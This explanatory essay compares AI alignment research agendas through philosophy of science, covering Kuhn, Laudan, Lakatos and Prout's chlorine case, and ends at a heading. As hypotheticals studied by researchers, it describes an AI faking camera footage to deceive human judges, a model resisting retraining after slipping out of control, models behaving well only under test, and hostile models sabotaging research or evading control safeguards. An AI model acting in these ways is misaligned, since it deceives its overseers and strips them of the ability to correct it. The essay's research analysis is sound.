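# Judging rival AI alignment research agendas before any of them has worked

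## The rival agendas and why none has been shown to work

AI alignment is research on making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. People in the field worry most about systems that do not exist yet, especially superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. They follow several research agendas. Each agenda is a sustained line of work with shared assumptions and methods and an account of how the work would help. The agendas make different assumptions about what future AI will be like, and nobody has shown that any of them works on the systems it is meant for.

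Funders still have to decide which agendas to support, and new researchers have to decide which to spend years on. In *ARC's research agenda*, a mathematician moving into AI safety asks whether each theoretical organisation has tractable mathematical work and whether it would matter if its programme succeeded. Mathematical training helps answer the first question, but a newcomer has to rely on experts for the second, and the experts disagree.

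Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, left his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he had never been more optimistic, though he counts the alignment of superintelligence as an unsolved problem. Paul Christiano, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), put the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives at 20–30%, and gave that as a reason to take charge of a theoretical institute and work on a backup. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, judged in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed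 for much longer.

### Four agendas

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. As Pachocki puts it, engineers grow such a network more than they design it. They repeat a simple optimisation step a vast number of times, and nobody writes down the procedure the network ends up using. Interpretability researchers assume that this procedure has parts a person can find and understand, and that this will remain true of far more capable networks. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, gives a reason to expect this. A more capable model can be better at acting aligned during a test, but it is not clearly better at doing so without thinking about the test. If that is right, inspecting a model's computations remains useful after inspecting its behaviour no longer is. The ambitious wing of the field aims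 to understand a network fully, ideally reliably enough to steer training. A pragmatic wing, which *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) treats as a separate agenda, uses lightweight tools for specific safety tasks.

AI control is research on using an AI safely even if it is misaligned and works against its overseers. Hubinger describes the aim as making it as hard as possible for a misaligned model to sabotage alignment research, so that people can still get useful research out of it. This depends on there being a range of capability in which an AI is strong enough to contribute but weak enough to control, and on AIs staying in that range long enough to matter. Hubinger calls control a second layer of defence that extends the useful period, and even optimists about such methods typically expect them to fail at some point.

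Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what reasoning, goals and agency are, with results meant to hold for advanced AI of any design. The field is small. Iliad, in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, planned for about 35 people at a conference on topics such as decision theory, causality, abstraction and logical induction (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements one cannot yet prove). The researchers assume that agency has general laws, and that people who don't know those laws will not know what they are building or what to ask of it. Success would be a set of definitions and theorems that clears up the present confusion about these concepts. Some in the field also want the theory to make testable predictions about current systems, but Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, finds it hard to see how experiments would bear on his work at all.

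The fourth agenda is worst-case theory, the approach of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano directs. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most proposals for preventing this depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they change with size. He wanted a training method that would work however those facts turn out. The research alternates between thinking of a plausible method and a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong.

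One of Christiano's examples is an AI that picks plans by showing human judges a predicted video of the outcome. In his story of how this could fail, the AI understands the world better than the judges do. It finds a plan that covertly gathers resources, takes over the cameras and makes them show a fake outcome that scores higher than any real one could. Christiano did not know whether this would ever happen, but he looked for another method because he could not rule it out. The approach would succeed if it produced a precise and economically competitive method for which nobody could tell such a story. In 2021 he gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding one. His second "victory condition" was a general account of why every method fails, which would at least show the extra assumptions that any solution needs.

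ARC's current work is narrower. It aims to find explanations of a network's behaviour automatically, use them to predict what the network would do in untested situations, and then train it against those predictions. Christiano describes two assumptions behind this plan. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than producing that behaviour by training. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

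*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses an arithmetic example to show how the kind of explanation ARC wants differs from ordinary testing. Every whole number *i* up to 2³⁰ gets a score λ(*i*), which is +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score. A sampler checks *m* numbers and reports their average, (1/*m*) Σλ(*i*). ARC's estimator starts from a reasoned guess of zero and corrects it only for the numbers it has checked, reporting (1/2³⁰) Σλ(*i*) over the same numbers. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers score +1, the sampler's answer is 0.04 and ARC's is about 0.00000004. Sampling relies on unseen cases resembling the seen ones, which is dangerous with a model that may behave well only while somebody is testing it.

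An explanation of this sort need not be readable. When asked about a chess-playing network, Christiano said that ARC's method would output a lower estimated chance of victory in games where the network is not trying to win, but would never output the statement that it is not trying. He considers ambitious interpretability quite similar to his own agenda but less likely to work.

### Where the assumptions conflict

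Much of the difference between these agendas is a division of labour. Hubinger recommends both interpretability and control in one list of things worth doing. Control and ARC's theory could also complement each other in principle. Control, if it works, would give researchers more time, which Christiano expects to be months or years, not decades. ARC's theory would then supply a method to use when that time runs out, if it works. Christiano calls the existing work great and thinks many people should continue it.

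The agendas conflict over how to use the extra time that control provides. Leike wants people to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, then let that model work out how to align superintelligence. He argues that people will be able to check its work because alignment research is their own field. If good research judgement proves hard to train, he would have the models try many things, filter the findings and repeatedly replicate the interesting ones. Control directly helps this plan by lengthening the period in which people can use such a model safely.

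Christiano expects those months to be chaotic, with immediate threats using up human attention, and he thinks conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance. He grants that AI will help and that more time could help a good deal, but he does not think this makes preparation irrelevant. The two forecasts cover the same period and cannot both be right. If Leike is right, ARC's staff are doing work that AI will soon do better, but if Christiano is right, a field that has put all its effort into gaining time may still have no alignment method when that time runs out.

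### Why there is no decisive success

None of the agendas can yet be tested on the systems that matter, because those systems don't exist. In January 2026 Leike described the field as still working "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what models produced. Hubinger had made the same point about the misbehaviour researchers had found up to then, since the models wrote out their misaligned reasoning in plain words and invented scenarios were enough to elicit it. Models have since moved closer to the systems that matter. By September Pachocki was describing models that are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he reported that OpenAI was less able to rely on monitoring their written reasoning. But a system far beyond people in nearly every domain would still be different, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn about it by studying today's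 models. Views range from expecting that a method that aligns present models will also align their successors to holding that success below that level of capability is no evidence at all about what happens above it.

Alignment researchers also might not be able to learn from a failed test the way engineers learn from a collapsed bridge, because the failure could prevent any further tests. Christiano describes a case in which developers penalise bad behaviour in training, and the model learns to avoid the penalty instead of the behaviour. If the model then slips out of control, the developers will want to detect the problem and retrain it, which gives the model a reason to stop them. A powerful enough system in wide enough use could probably stop them permanently.

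Transformer reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, still fears there will be too little time for trial and error. Garriga-Alonso disagrees, arguing that the field can fail many times and learn from it because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. His reasons are that new models need a great deal of capital, they improve slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth. Leike also counts on a gradual transition, but warns that capabilities might improve much more rapidly as AI takes over more of AI research. Judging whether the field can learn from failure therefore requires a forecast of how fast AI will progress.

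The agendas also disagree about what would count as a test. Late in 2025, Hubinger called most current large language models pretty well aligned. Some months later, Christiano wrote that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. A reader of his essay asked how methods that already fail could have a 70–80% chance of lasting until superhuman AI. Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. Present methods pass that test but fail the reader's, which was whether models do what people intend.

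The agendas also disagree about what counts as evidence of progress. ARC counts a result if an estimator beats sampling on a given network. Control researchers test whether a hostile model could get past the safeguards, while Altair thinks an experiment may have no bearing on the question. Even researchers who agree on a measurement can disagree about whether the result is good enough. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that models have become more aligned on several measures as they became more capable, but argues that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes.

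### Kuhn's pre-paradigm period

Researchers often describe this situation using the term "paradigm" from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm is a shared set of concepts, theories, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Before a field has one, its members share no theory or settled body of facts, and each rival school starts over from its own foundations. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, by Daniel Tan, cites Kuhn's view that research at this stage is little more than collecting facts, mostly at random.

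The pre-paradigm period ends when one approach outdoes its competitors at solving a few problems that practitioners already consider acute. Kuhn's example was electricity. Several schools of eighteenth-century experimenters had competing theories, and Benjamin Franklin's prevailed largely because it explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge that had puzzled them all. His theory still could not account for every known case of electrical repulsion, but it solved the problem people cared about, which was enough for others to build on. Researchers then do what Kuhn called "normal science", working through puzzles inside the paradigm until unsolved anomalies pile up, a crisis sets in and a new paradigm takes over.

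Whether alignment is pre-paradigmatic is in dispute. In a short note titled *Pre-paradigmatic*, the research group Dovetail applies the term to agent foundations and to alignment more generally, arguing that researchers lack agreed concepts, theories and methods, though they do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need a paradigm. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms* complains that people who use the term do not seem to share a precise meaning for it, and that most of them have not read Kuhn.

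Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that interpretability took nearly everything from computational neuroscience, including the ideas that networks represent things and that a representation can spread across many neurons, and the practice of disabling a part to see what changes. On his account, the field has since been through two smaller paradigms and by 2025 had entered a crisis, without a satisfactory definition even of its basic unit, the "feature", which puts it well past a pre-paradigm period. He concedes that this verdict depends on treating interpretability as a branch of neuroscience, and that as a branch of machine learning it could quite validly be called pre-paradigmatic.

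This inheritance from neuroscience may not be worth much. Tan's *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* describes applying neuroscience techniques to a microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level. Knocking out parts one at a time completely fails to reveal how the chip works. Sharkey himself says computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress. So even if he is right about the history, his opponents may be right that interpretability has no paradigm good enough for the safety problems people want it to solve, which is what matters to a funder.

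The label is awkward for agent foundations for another reason. *Empirical vs mathematical joints of nature* records Altair's doubt about what a paradigm would be in a subject closer to mathematics than to science, unless it just means a set of methods that people agree solve problems. Others object that alignment as a whole is a problem to solve rather than a phenomenon to study, so settling on a single paradigm could lock in the wrong definition of the problem too early.

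People also disagree about how a field gets out of this condition. Some advise researchers to spend a lot of effort explaining their assumptions and tools to each other, so that a common framework can form. Critics think this gets Kuhn backwards. On their reading, paradigms come from impressive results that solve problems people outside one's own school already thought important, not from discussion. They therefore advise researchers to find out what rival schools want solved and solve it with their own methods.

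The Franklin case favours the critics, but their advice requires a problem that rival schools both care about and can work on now, and alignment has few of those. One candidate is AlgZoo, ARC's collection of very small trained networks, one of which has only 432 parameters. Christiano says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks, and he doubts that any existing interpretability method can handle the AlgZoo models either. If someone explained them to ARC's standard, both ARC and interpretability researchers would have reason to accept the result. Control researchers would have less reason to be impressed, since fully explaining a 432-parameter network does not help anyone control a large model.

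## What philosophy of science says about backing unproven programmes

People choosing among alignment agendas have nothing comparable to Franklin's account of the Leyden jar, a success his rivals could examine before deciding whether to follow him. Philosophers of science have closely studied choices among unproven ideas since the 1970s, under the name of pursuit-worthiness, meaning how far an idea deserves further work, as distinct from belief.

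### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

The American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it in a 1977 book. Fischer (2025) explains in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* that accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, for example when deciding whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer, while pursuing a theory means working on it. Scientists often pursue theories that are plainly less worthy of belief than their rivals. Laudan thought they had to, because every new theory starts with less support than the established one and would never gain more if scientists worked only on what they already believed.

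Laudan argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, but decide which theory to pursue by how fast each is solving problems now. Suppose an old theory has solved forty problems in fifty years but only one in the past five, while a new theory has solved six, all in the past five years. An engineer designing an instrument should rely on the old theory, while a doctoral student has good reason to work on the new one, even if they agree on all the evidence.

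Laudan's rate of progress does not explain why two people who are both choosing what to work on would disagree, since by that measure they should choose the same programme. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, uses cases from astronomy, geology and biology to argue that many disputes that seem to be about which theory is more successful today are really about which is more promising. The two sides expect different things of the theories in future, or they care about different questions, data and methods. A programme can deserve work because it addresses an important question, even if it has made no progress in answering it.

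The disagreement between Christiano and Leike fits this description. Both say that nobody has solved the alignment of superintelligence, and they largely agree about what existing methods have achieved. They disagree about how good AI systems will soon be at alignment research, and so about which problems people should work on now. They could argue for years about whether current methods "work" without addressing that disagreement.

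Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, use general relativity to illustrate a weakness in Laudan's rate of progress as a criterion. Physicists worked on Einstein's theory intensively for about a decade after 1915. Then most of them moved to more fashionable subjects, and the theory stagnated until it was revived in the mid-1950s. If a programme were worth pursuing only while it progressed quickly, the few who stayed with relativity should have left too. Laudan wrote only that it is always rational to pursue the fastest-moving programme, which does not make every other choice irrational. But a funder who ranked programmes by their rate of progress would have ranked relativity low, mainly because so few people were working on it.

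Agent foundations is also a very small field and is in a similar position. Counting solved problems per researcher would be fairer to small fields, but the alignment agendas disagree on what counts as a solved problem, so there is no agreed count to use.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Imre Lakatos argued in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that we should judge research programmes rather than individual theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. Scientists revise their theories constantly, but the hard core stays the same.

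Lakatos's main example was Newton's programme, whose hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. An astronomer cannot predict a planet's position from these laws alone, and has to add auxiliary hypotheses about the masses and positions of the bodies involved and about how light passes through the atmosphere. Lakatos called these the protective belt. If the core *C* and the auxiliary hypotheses *A* together imply an observation *O*, and *O* does not occur, then *C* and *A* cannot both be true. Logic alone does not determine which to give up. Newtonians kept *C* and changed *A*, for example by proposing that an unseen body might be pulling a planet off its path.

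A programme also contains hints about how to develop the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. He knew this was wrong, because his third law does not allow the sun to stay still. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, turned the points into solid balls, and let the balls spin and pull on each other. He made most of these changes to solve mathematical and theoretical problems, and worried about the data only near the end. Lakatos concluded that evidence against an early version of a programme matters very little, since its supporters already expect to replace that version.

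People could use this reasoning to protect any belief from any evidence, so Lakatos needed a way to tell a good defence from a bad one. He called a programme progressive if its successive versions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only explain failures after the event, or if its new predictions keep failing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives his favourite examples of each. Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet seen in 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and when it happened in Russia, they found an explanation.

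At first Lakatos counted a prediction as new only if nobody already knew the fact it predicted. Oddly, this gave general relativity no credit for explaining a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. His colleague Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact should also count if nobody had designed the programme's core to explain it. The amendment is useful for interpretability, where researchers often know what a network does before they try to explain how.

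### Prout and the weight of chlorine

In 1815 William Prout, a physician, published an anonymous paper claiming that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of the weight of hydrogen. The underlying idea was that all other atoms are made of hydrogen. Chlorine did not fit, because careful measurements put its weight at about 35.5.

Lakatos pointed out that this measurement counts against Prout only if the sample was pure chlorine. Chemists believed it was pure because they had put the gas through an accepted series of purifications (Lakatos imagines seventeen), which they assumed would always yield a single pure element. Prout's supporters could reject that assumption and look for better ways to purify the gas. The conflict was then between two theories, one about atomic weights and one about purification, rather than between a theory and a fact.

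The supporters improved chemical analysis, but chlorine's measured atomic weight stayed at 35.5. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas gave up and declared that the hypothesis had no foundation. Marignac, another chemist, replied at once that even if Stas's experiments were perfectly exact, the methods behind them could still be imperfect. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages. He was nearly right, but the theories he proposed for separating the components were false.

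Ernest Rutherford's school, which included Frederick Soddy, found the answer in the early twentieth century. An element can have isotopes, which are atoms that differ in weight but behave identically in every chemical reaction. About three quarters of the atoms in natural chlorine weigh close to 35 and about one quarter close to 37, and ¾ × 35 + ¼ × 37 = 35.5. Chemical purification could never have separated them. Soddy compared the old precision measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

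Lakatos concluded that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme, but this is too generous to serve as advice to a funder. Researchers in a distant programme, not Prout's supporters, discovered the isotopes as a by-product of their work. Lakatos remarks that Prout's supporters never dreamt of trying to separate elements with powerful centrifuges. Someone who funded them from 1860 to 1910 would have paid for fifty years of purification that could not succeed.

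Lakatos also made the history neater than it was. In his main text he writes that Prout knew about the anomalies and blamed impure samples, but he admits in a footnote that Prout denied there were any and put chlorine's atomic weight at exactly 36. In *Elements and Atoms*, a collection of classic chemistry texts, the editor describes Prout's paper as "full of unwarranted assumptions". Lakatos also chose a case that ended well, but a chemist in 1860 had no way to tell Prout's hypothesis from false ones that had the same kind of trouble.

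Still, the case shows that an exact and repeatable measurement can mislead a whole field when everyone shares a hidden assumption. A test of an AI model relies on such an assumption, namely that the model would behave the same way outside the test.

### When to quit

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist*, objected that nobody can act on Lakatos's standards unless they come with a time limit. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, so its supporters can always ask for more time. Because Lakatos set no limit, Feyerabend called his standards "verbal ornaments".

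Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with advising people what to do about it. In Lakatos's view, a scientist may stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, provided he admits its poor record. He wrote that it is rational to play a risky game, and that "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". But he also said that journal editors should refuse papers from people who stay with such a programme, and that research foundations should refuse them money.

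Those recommendations revive Feyerabend's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a dilemma for Lakatos. If funders act on his appraisals, they will end some programmes that would have recovered. If nobody has to act on them, his position is hard to distinguish from Feyerabend's, that the only rule that would not exclude some of the best science is "anything goes". Lakatos died in 1974 without publishing an answer. One of the encyclopedia entry's two authors has tried to construct one for him, but the entry still describes the problem as open.

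A research programme judged to be degenerating can still recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, who worked closely with Lakatos, compared two programmes that sought to explain why groups differ in average IQ, one by environment and the other by heredity. He judged the environmental programme to be degenerating relative to the hereditary one. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that scores had risen massively between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme moved into the lead. Neural networks later made a similar comeback in AI.

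Alignment research has a time limit of sorts, because an agenda that succeeds only after superintelligence has arrived has failed at its purpose, however good the science. By contrast, a chemist in 1860 could be wrong about Prout's hypothesis for fifty years without much harm. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer argue in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that whether an idea is worth pursuing depends on who would pursue it (a single scientist or a whole community) and on the goals, practical as well as intellectual, that the work is meant to serve. A mathematician who wants to understand agency and a funder who wants a usable safety method within five years can therefore reach opposite conclusions about agent foundations, and both can be right. But to apply such a time limit, the funder needs a forecast of AI progress, and people disagree about that too.

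### Weighing benefits against costs

Charles Sanders Peirce treated choosing which hypotheses to test as a problem of economics. He observed that there are a great many hypotheses and that testing each one takes time, energy and money. Modern followers such as Fischer compare the expected gain in knowledge from a project with the resources it would require. If each possible outcome *i* of a project has probability *pᵢ* and value *gᵢ*, the expected gain is Σ *pᵢgᵢ*.

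A small change in an estimate can reverse the ranking of two projects. For example, if project A has a 10% chance of a gain worth 100 and costs 5, its expected net value is 10 − 5 = 5. If project B has an 80% chance of a gain worth 10 and costs 2, its expected net value is 8 − 2 = 6. B ranks higher, but raising A's chance of success to 12% would make A worth 7 and put it first. Nobody can estimate a figure like Christiano's 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals to within two percentage points, so the formula cannot rank a long shot against a safe project when their expected values are close.

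The formula does remind people to count what they would learn from failure. Duerr and Fischer describe "no-lose theorems", arguments that a project will be worthwhile whatever the result. For example, physicists expected to learn something important from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not it produced the Higgs boson. Christiano's two victory conditions for worst-case theory look similar, since he would count either finding an alignment method or explaining why every method fails as a success. But his research could end without doing either, whereas the collider was bound to find the particle or rule it out.

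Duerr and Fischer's own "virtue-economic" account replaces the numbers with judgement. The benefits are the theoretical virtues an idea can reasonably be expected to have once developed. Their list follows one by Kuhn and includes fit with the evidence, explanatory power, the ability to connect separate phenomena, consistency, agreement with other knowledge, simplicity and fertility (leading to further ideas and predictions). They also count indirect benefits, such as a new calculating technique that remains useful after the original idea has failed. They weigh these benefits against the effort and materials needed to investigate the idea. Simple or familiar ideas usually need less of both, so simplicity and familiarity can be used as signs that an idea will take less to investigate.

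Duerr and Fischer use virtues such as simplicity and fertility only to judge what is worth working on. Their approach therefore does not require these virtues to be signs of truth, which many philosophers doubt. Evaluators must be competent and impartial, and they must weigh the virtues consistently with their judgements about other cases. A funder who excuses a lack of experimental results in agent foundations because the mathematics is deep would have to do the same for an equally deep theory she dislikes.

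Competent evaluators can still disagree under this account, because they may weigh the virtues differently or mean different things by them. Copernicus's system, for example, explained the general pattern of planetary motion much more simply than the Earth-centred one, but it was no simpler for calculating a planet's position. Šešelja and colleagues add that some options cannot be ranked. If two theories each do better on a different criterion, and the evaluator does not prefer either criterion, then neither theory is the better choice. Cost can also change which combination of programmes is best, since a funder may do better to back two decent programmes than a slightly more promising one that would use up the whole budget.

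### Doubts about any general criterion

Philosophers have proposed many criteria of this sort. *What Should We Do in Science?* reproduces a list of seven that the philosopher Jamie Shaw compiled in 2022. Three of them are to favour ideas that are most likely to be true for the least expense, ideas that are likely to unify a field or open new areas of research, and practices that other people can repeat and build on. A small improvement to a standard method might do well on the first of these and badly on the second.

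Shaw also doubts that any general criterion can work. *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* (Virmajoki, 2023) sets out the argument, which Shaw takes from Feyerabend. People judge a new idea by present knowledge and present standards of good work. Some of the most valuable research, including Galileo's, clashed with the knowledge and standards of its time, so a criterion based on them would have ruled it out. Successful research can also change the standards themselves. It should then be judged by the standards that exist after it has succeeded, which nobody has when deciding whether to begin.

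Virmajoki accepts that nobody can predict what science will discover, but argues that we can choose research without such predictions. Engineers do not know whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, yet they can judge whether a planned experiment is good enough to help them find out. He recommends writing down several possible futures and asking which of them each criterion for choosing research would prepare people for. For instance, some philosophers want science to keep alternative theories in reserve, which makes sense if the accepted theories may one day run into a crisis, but would be wasted effort if no crisis ever comes.

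This is a sensible way to examine a criterion, but it gives no estimate of how likely each future is, which a funder with a fixed budget needs to know. Shaw thinks people can predict some aspects of research fairly well in some settings, and he does not want funders to stop judging proposals. His challenge is most serious for work meant to replace a field's basic concepts, because present standards are least likely to survive there. Agent foundations fits that description much better than control, where people can already ask whether a given safeguard stops a given attack.

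### The no-alternatives argument

Scientists sometimes defend an untested theory by pointing out that nobody has found a suitable alternative. Physicists have said this of string theory, which experiments cannot yet test. In 2015, Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger published a proof that failure to find alternatives can be evidence for a theory. Let *T* be the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it fits all the relevant observations, including future ones. Let *F* be the fact that scientists have searched for an alternative and found none. Let *Y* be the number of suitable alternatives, whether or not anyone has thought of them, and let *D* be the difficulty of finding them. The argument has five premises.

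1. *F* bears on *T* only through *Y*. Someone who already knew how many alternatives exist would learn nothing more about the theory from the failed search.
2. *Y* and *D* are independent. The number of alternatives gives no information about how hard they are to find.
3. A failed search is no more likely when there are more alternatives, and no less likely when the problem is harder.
4. The theory is no more likely to be adequate when there are more alternatives.
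5. The number of alternatives makes a real difference in at least one case. For some pair of possible values of *Y*, the smaller number makes both a failed search and the adequacy of the theory strictly more likely.

It follows that P(*T* | *F*) > P(*T*), because the failed search makes small values of *Y* more probable, and the theory is more likely to be adequate when *Y* is small.

How much a failed search for alternatives raises the theory's probability depends on how good the search was, and the proof does not quantify the increase. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no alternatives exist and an 80% chance that many do. The theory has a 60% chance of being adequate if there are none and a 10% chance if there are many, so its overall chance before the search is 20%. If an excellent search, one that would miss existing alternatives only 5% of the time, finds none, the theory's chance rises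 to about 52%. If the search would miss them 95% of the time, the chance rises only to 20.4%.

Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that their evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. This suggests that scientific searches for alternatives are often poor. His main cases are the theories of heredity of Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. The chemists who weighed chlorine were in the same position, since nobody had the idea of an isotope for most of the nineteenth century. Dawid's answer is to look at a field's record, because if theories without known rivals have usually succeeded there, the field's searches are probably good. Alignment has no such record, because nobody has yet been able to check any method on the systems it is meant for.

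Defenders of an alignment agenda can't show that it will probably work by saying that nobody has a better plan, and the weakness of the search for alternatives is only one reason. Premise 4 is plausible for theories because some description of nature must be right, so ruling out rivals leaves more probability for the ones that remain. But it's possible that no alignment plan will work. A lack of good alternatives may be a sign that the problem is very hard, which would make the one plan on offer less likely to succeed.

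The effect can be large. In an example with the same 20% chance that no alternatives exist, the plan might have a 10% chance of working if there are none and a 50% chance if there are many other workable plans, because the problem is then easy. Its overall chance of working is 42% before the search and falls to about 17% after an excellent search finds nothing else.

"Nobody has a better plan" is a better argument for pursuit. People can reasonably work on the most promising plan they have, even if it will probably fail. The argument does not show that the plan should get all the money, because a funder could also pay people to look for new plans, and Stanford's history suggests there may be some to find. It also does not justify relying on the plan. A company that builds a superintelligence because it trusts an alignment method has accepted that method in Laudan's sense, which goes beyond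 pursuing it. The company therefore needs evidence that the method works.

### Interpretability, control and agent foundations

Alignment agendas have no official hard core, and their members might dispute any attempt to write one down. Prout never stated a programme in Lakatos's sense either.

For ambitious mechanistic interpretability, a reasonable candidate for the hard core is the assumption that networks have parts people can understand, however capable the networks become. The protective belt includes ideas about what the parts are and which tools can find them. One such idea is that a network represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity, so a weighted sum of that activity can read off the concept. Kenneth Li and colleagues seemed to have found a counterexample when they trained a small network on move lists from the board game Othello. They could recover the position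 of the pieces from the network's activity, but only with a method more complicated than a weighted sum.

In 2023 Neel Nanda kept the idea of directions but changed an auxiliary assumption. He looked for pieces belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of the "black" and "white" pieces Li's group had looked for. A weighted sum then worked well, and altering the network's activity along those directions changed its moves as expected. This is a progressive shift in Lakatos's sense, and it took months, whereas Prout's hypothesis had needed a century. Other predictions have gone badly, including the hope that sparse autoencoders (tools that rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features) would detect harmful requests better than simpler methods.

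Successes on small networks support the belt more than the core, because the core includes a claim about networks that do not exist yet. A stronger test would be to use a model's internal computations to predict a behaviour that nobody has seen, and have other researchers try to produce it. Repeated success as models grew would be good evidence for the core. Researchers could always blame their tools for repeated failures, though, and Lakatos's standards give no point at which they should stop. Pragmatic interpretability is even harder to judge by those standards, because its researchers will use any method that works and so have hardly any core to defend. Laudan's question of how many problems they are solving suits them better.

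The core of AI control is the assumption that a useful but controllable range of capability exists and will last long enough to matter. Particular safeguards make up the protective belt. Control researchers already make predictions of a sort when they have a model attack their safeguards and estimate from the result how often a truly hostile model would get through. They could make a riskier prediction by stating in advance the capability level at which a given set of safeguards will fail, then checking it as new models come out. Control researchers expect their safeguards to fail eventually, so a late failure would not count against the programme. The programme would be degenerating if each new model got past the safeguards in a way nobody had foreseen and researchers only patched the hole afterwards.

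The theoretical virtues are not much help in judging control research. Control researchers are not trying to explain anything, so it would be unfair to mark them down for lacking explanatory depth. The value of the time they gain also depends on what other people do with it, which an appraisal of control alone cannot include.

The core of agent foundations is the assumption that agency has general laws, and the belt consists of particular definitions and formal models. John Wentworth's work on natural abstraction comes closest to making an empirical prediction. Wentworth proposes that very different minds learning about the same world will mostly arrive at the same high-level concepts. If so, separately trained networks should share many concepts with each other and with people, and researchers can look for these in current models. Finding them would support natural abstraction but would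 provide little evidence about logical induction or decision theory.

Lakatos is more patient with mathematical work than his emphasis on prediction suggests. He thought the real difficulties of a strong programme are often mathematical, and he gave programmes credit for the mathematics they inspired. By his account, the problem of treating planets as solid balls helped delay Newton's *Principia* by more than a decade. But Newton eventually returned to the planets. If Altair is right that experiments may have no bearing on his work, Lakatos's account offers no way to distinguish a theory of agency at Newton's early stage from one that will never apply to real systems.

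*Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a short online essay, suggests judging a research paradigm by the paradigms it leads to. Its author had asked Wentworth whether natural abstraction was a good paradigm for alignment. Wentworth said it was not, but that it would probably produce one closer to the right one, which he guessed was about three paradigms away. The author also recalls, with some doubt about the details, Wentworth's criticism of control. He argued that control researchers could make progress on their chosen problem, but that solving it would not be enough to solve alignment and working on it did not seem likely to lead to better paradigms.

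This is close to the virtue of fertility, and it credits work that will itself become obsolete, as Newton's first models did. Shaw's objection applies most strongly to this criterion, because people would need the later paradigm's standards to know whether that paradigm is an improvement. The essay concedes that nobody may be able to answer the question accurately. A programme's history offers some evidence. On Sharkey's account, interpretability has already produced two small paradigms and reached a crisis, so it can at least generate successors, though people still dispute whether they were good.

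One commenter on the essay proposes an easier question to answer, which is whether the value of the research depends on its assumptions being right or whether much of it would come from finding out where they are wrong. Work on natural abstraction does fairly well by this measure, because anyone hoping to read or specify an AI's goals would need to know if different networks had very different concepts. Control does less well, because if the range of capability in which AIs can be controlled is very narrow, people may find out too late to use the information.

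Ryan Greenblatt, the control researcher in the recalled exchange, did not remember it but thought it plausible. He replied that control should help people get a huge amount of useful work out of AIs, which could plausibly help to align superintelligence. On this view, control research could lead to better paradigms without supplying the ideas itself, because the AIs would come up with them. Christiano and Leike disagree about whether AIs will be good enough at conceptual research to do this.

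## Arguments that an agenda can or cannot reach the goal

Wentworth and Greenblatt disagree about control, and each argues from what would happen if control research succeeded rather than from an experiment. Alignment researchers often argue this way because they can examine a plan long before anyone can test it. If a critic can show that a plan would miss its goal even if every part worked, a funder learns something important for very little money. But these arguments are about AI systems that nobody has seen, and researchers disagree about how detailed such an argument must be before anyone should change course because of it.

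### The sharp left turn

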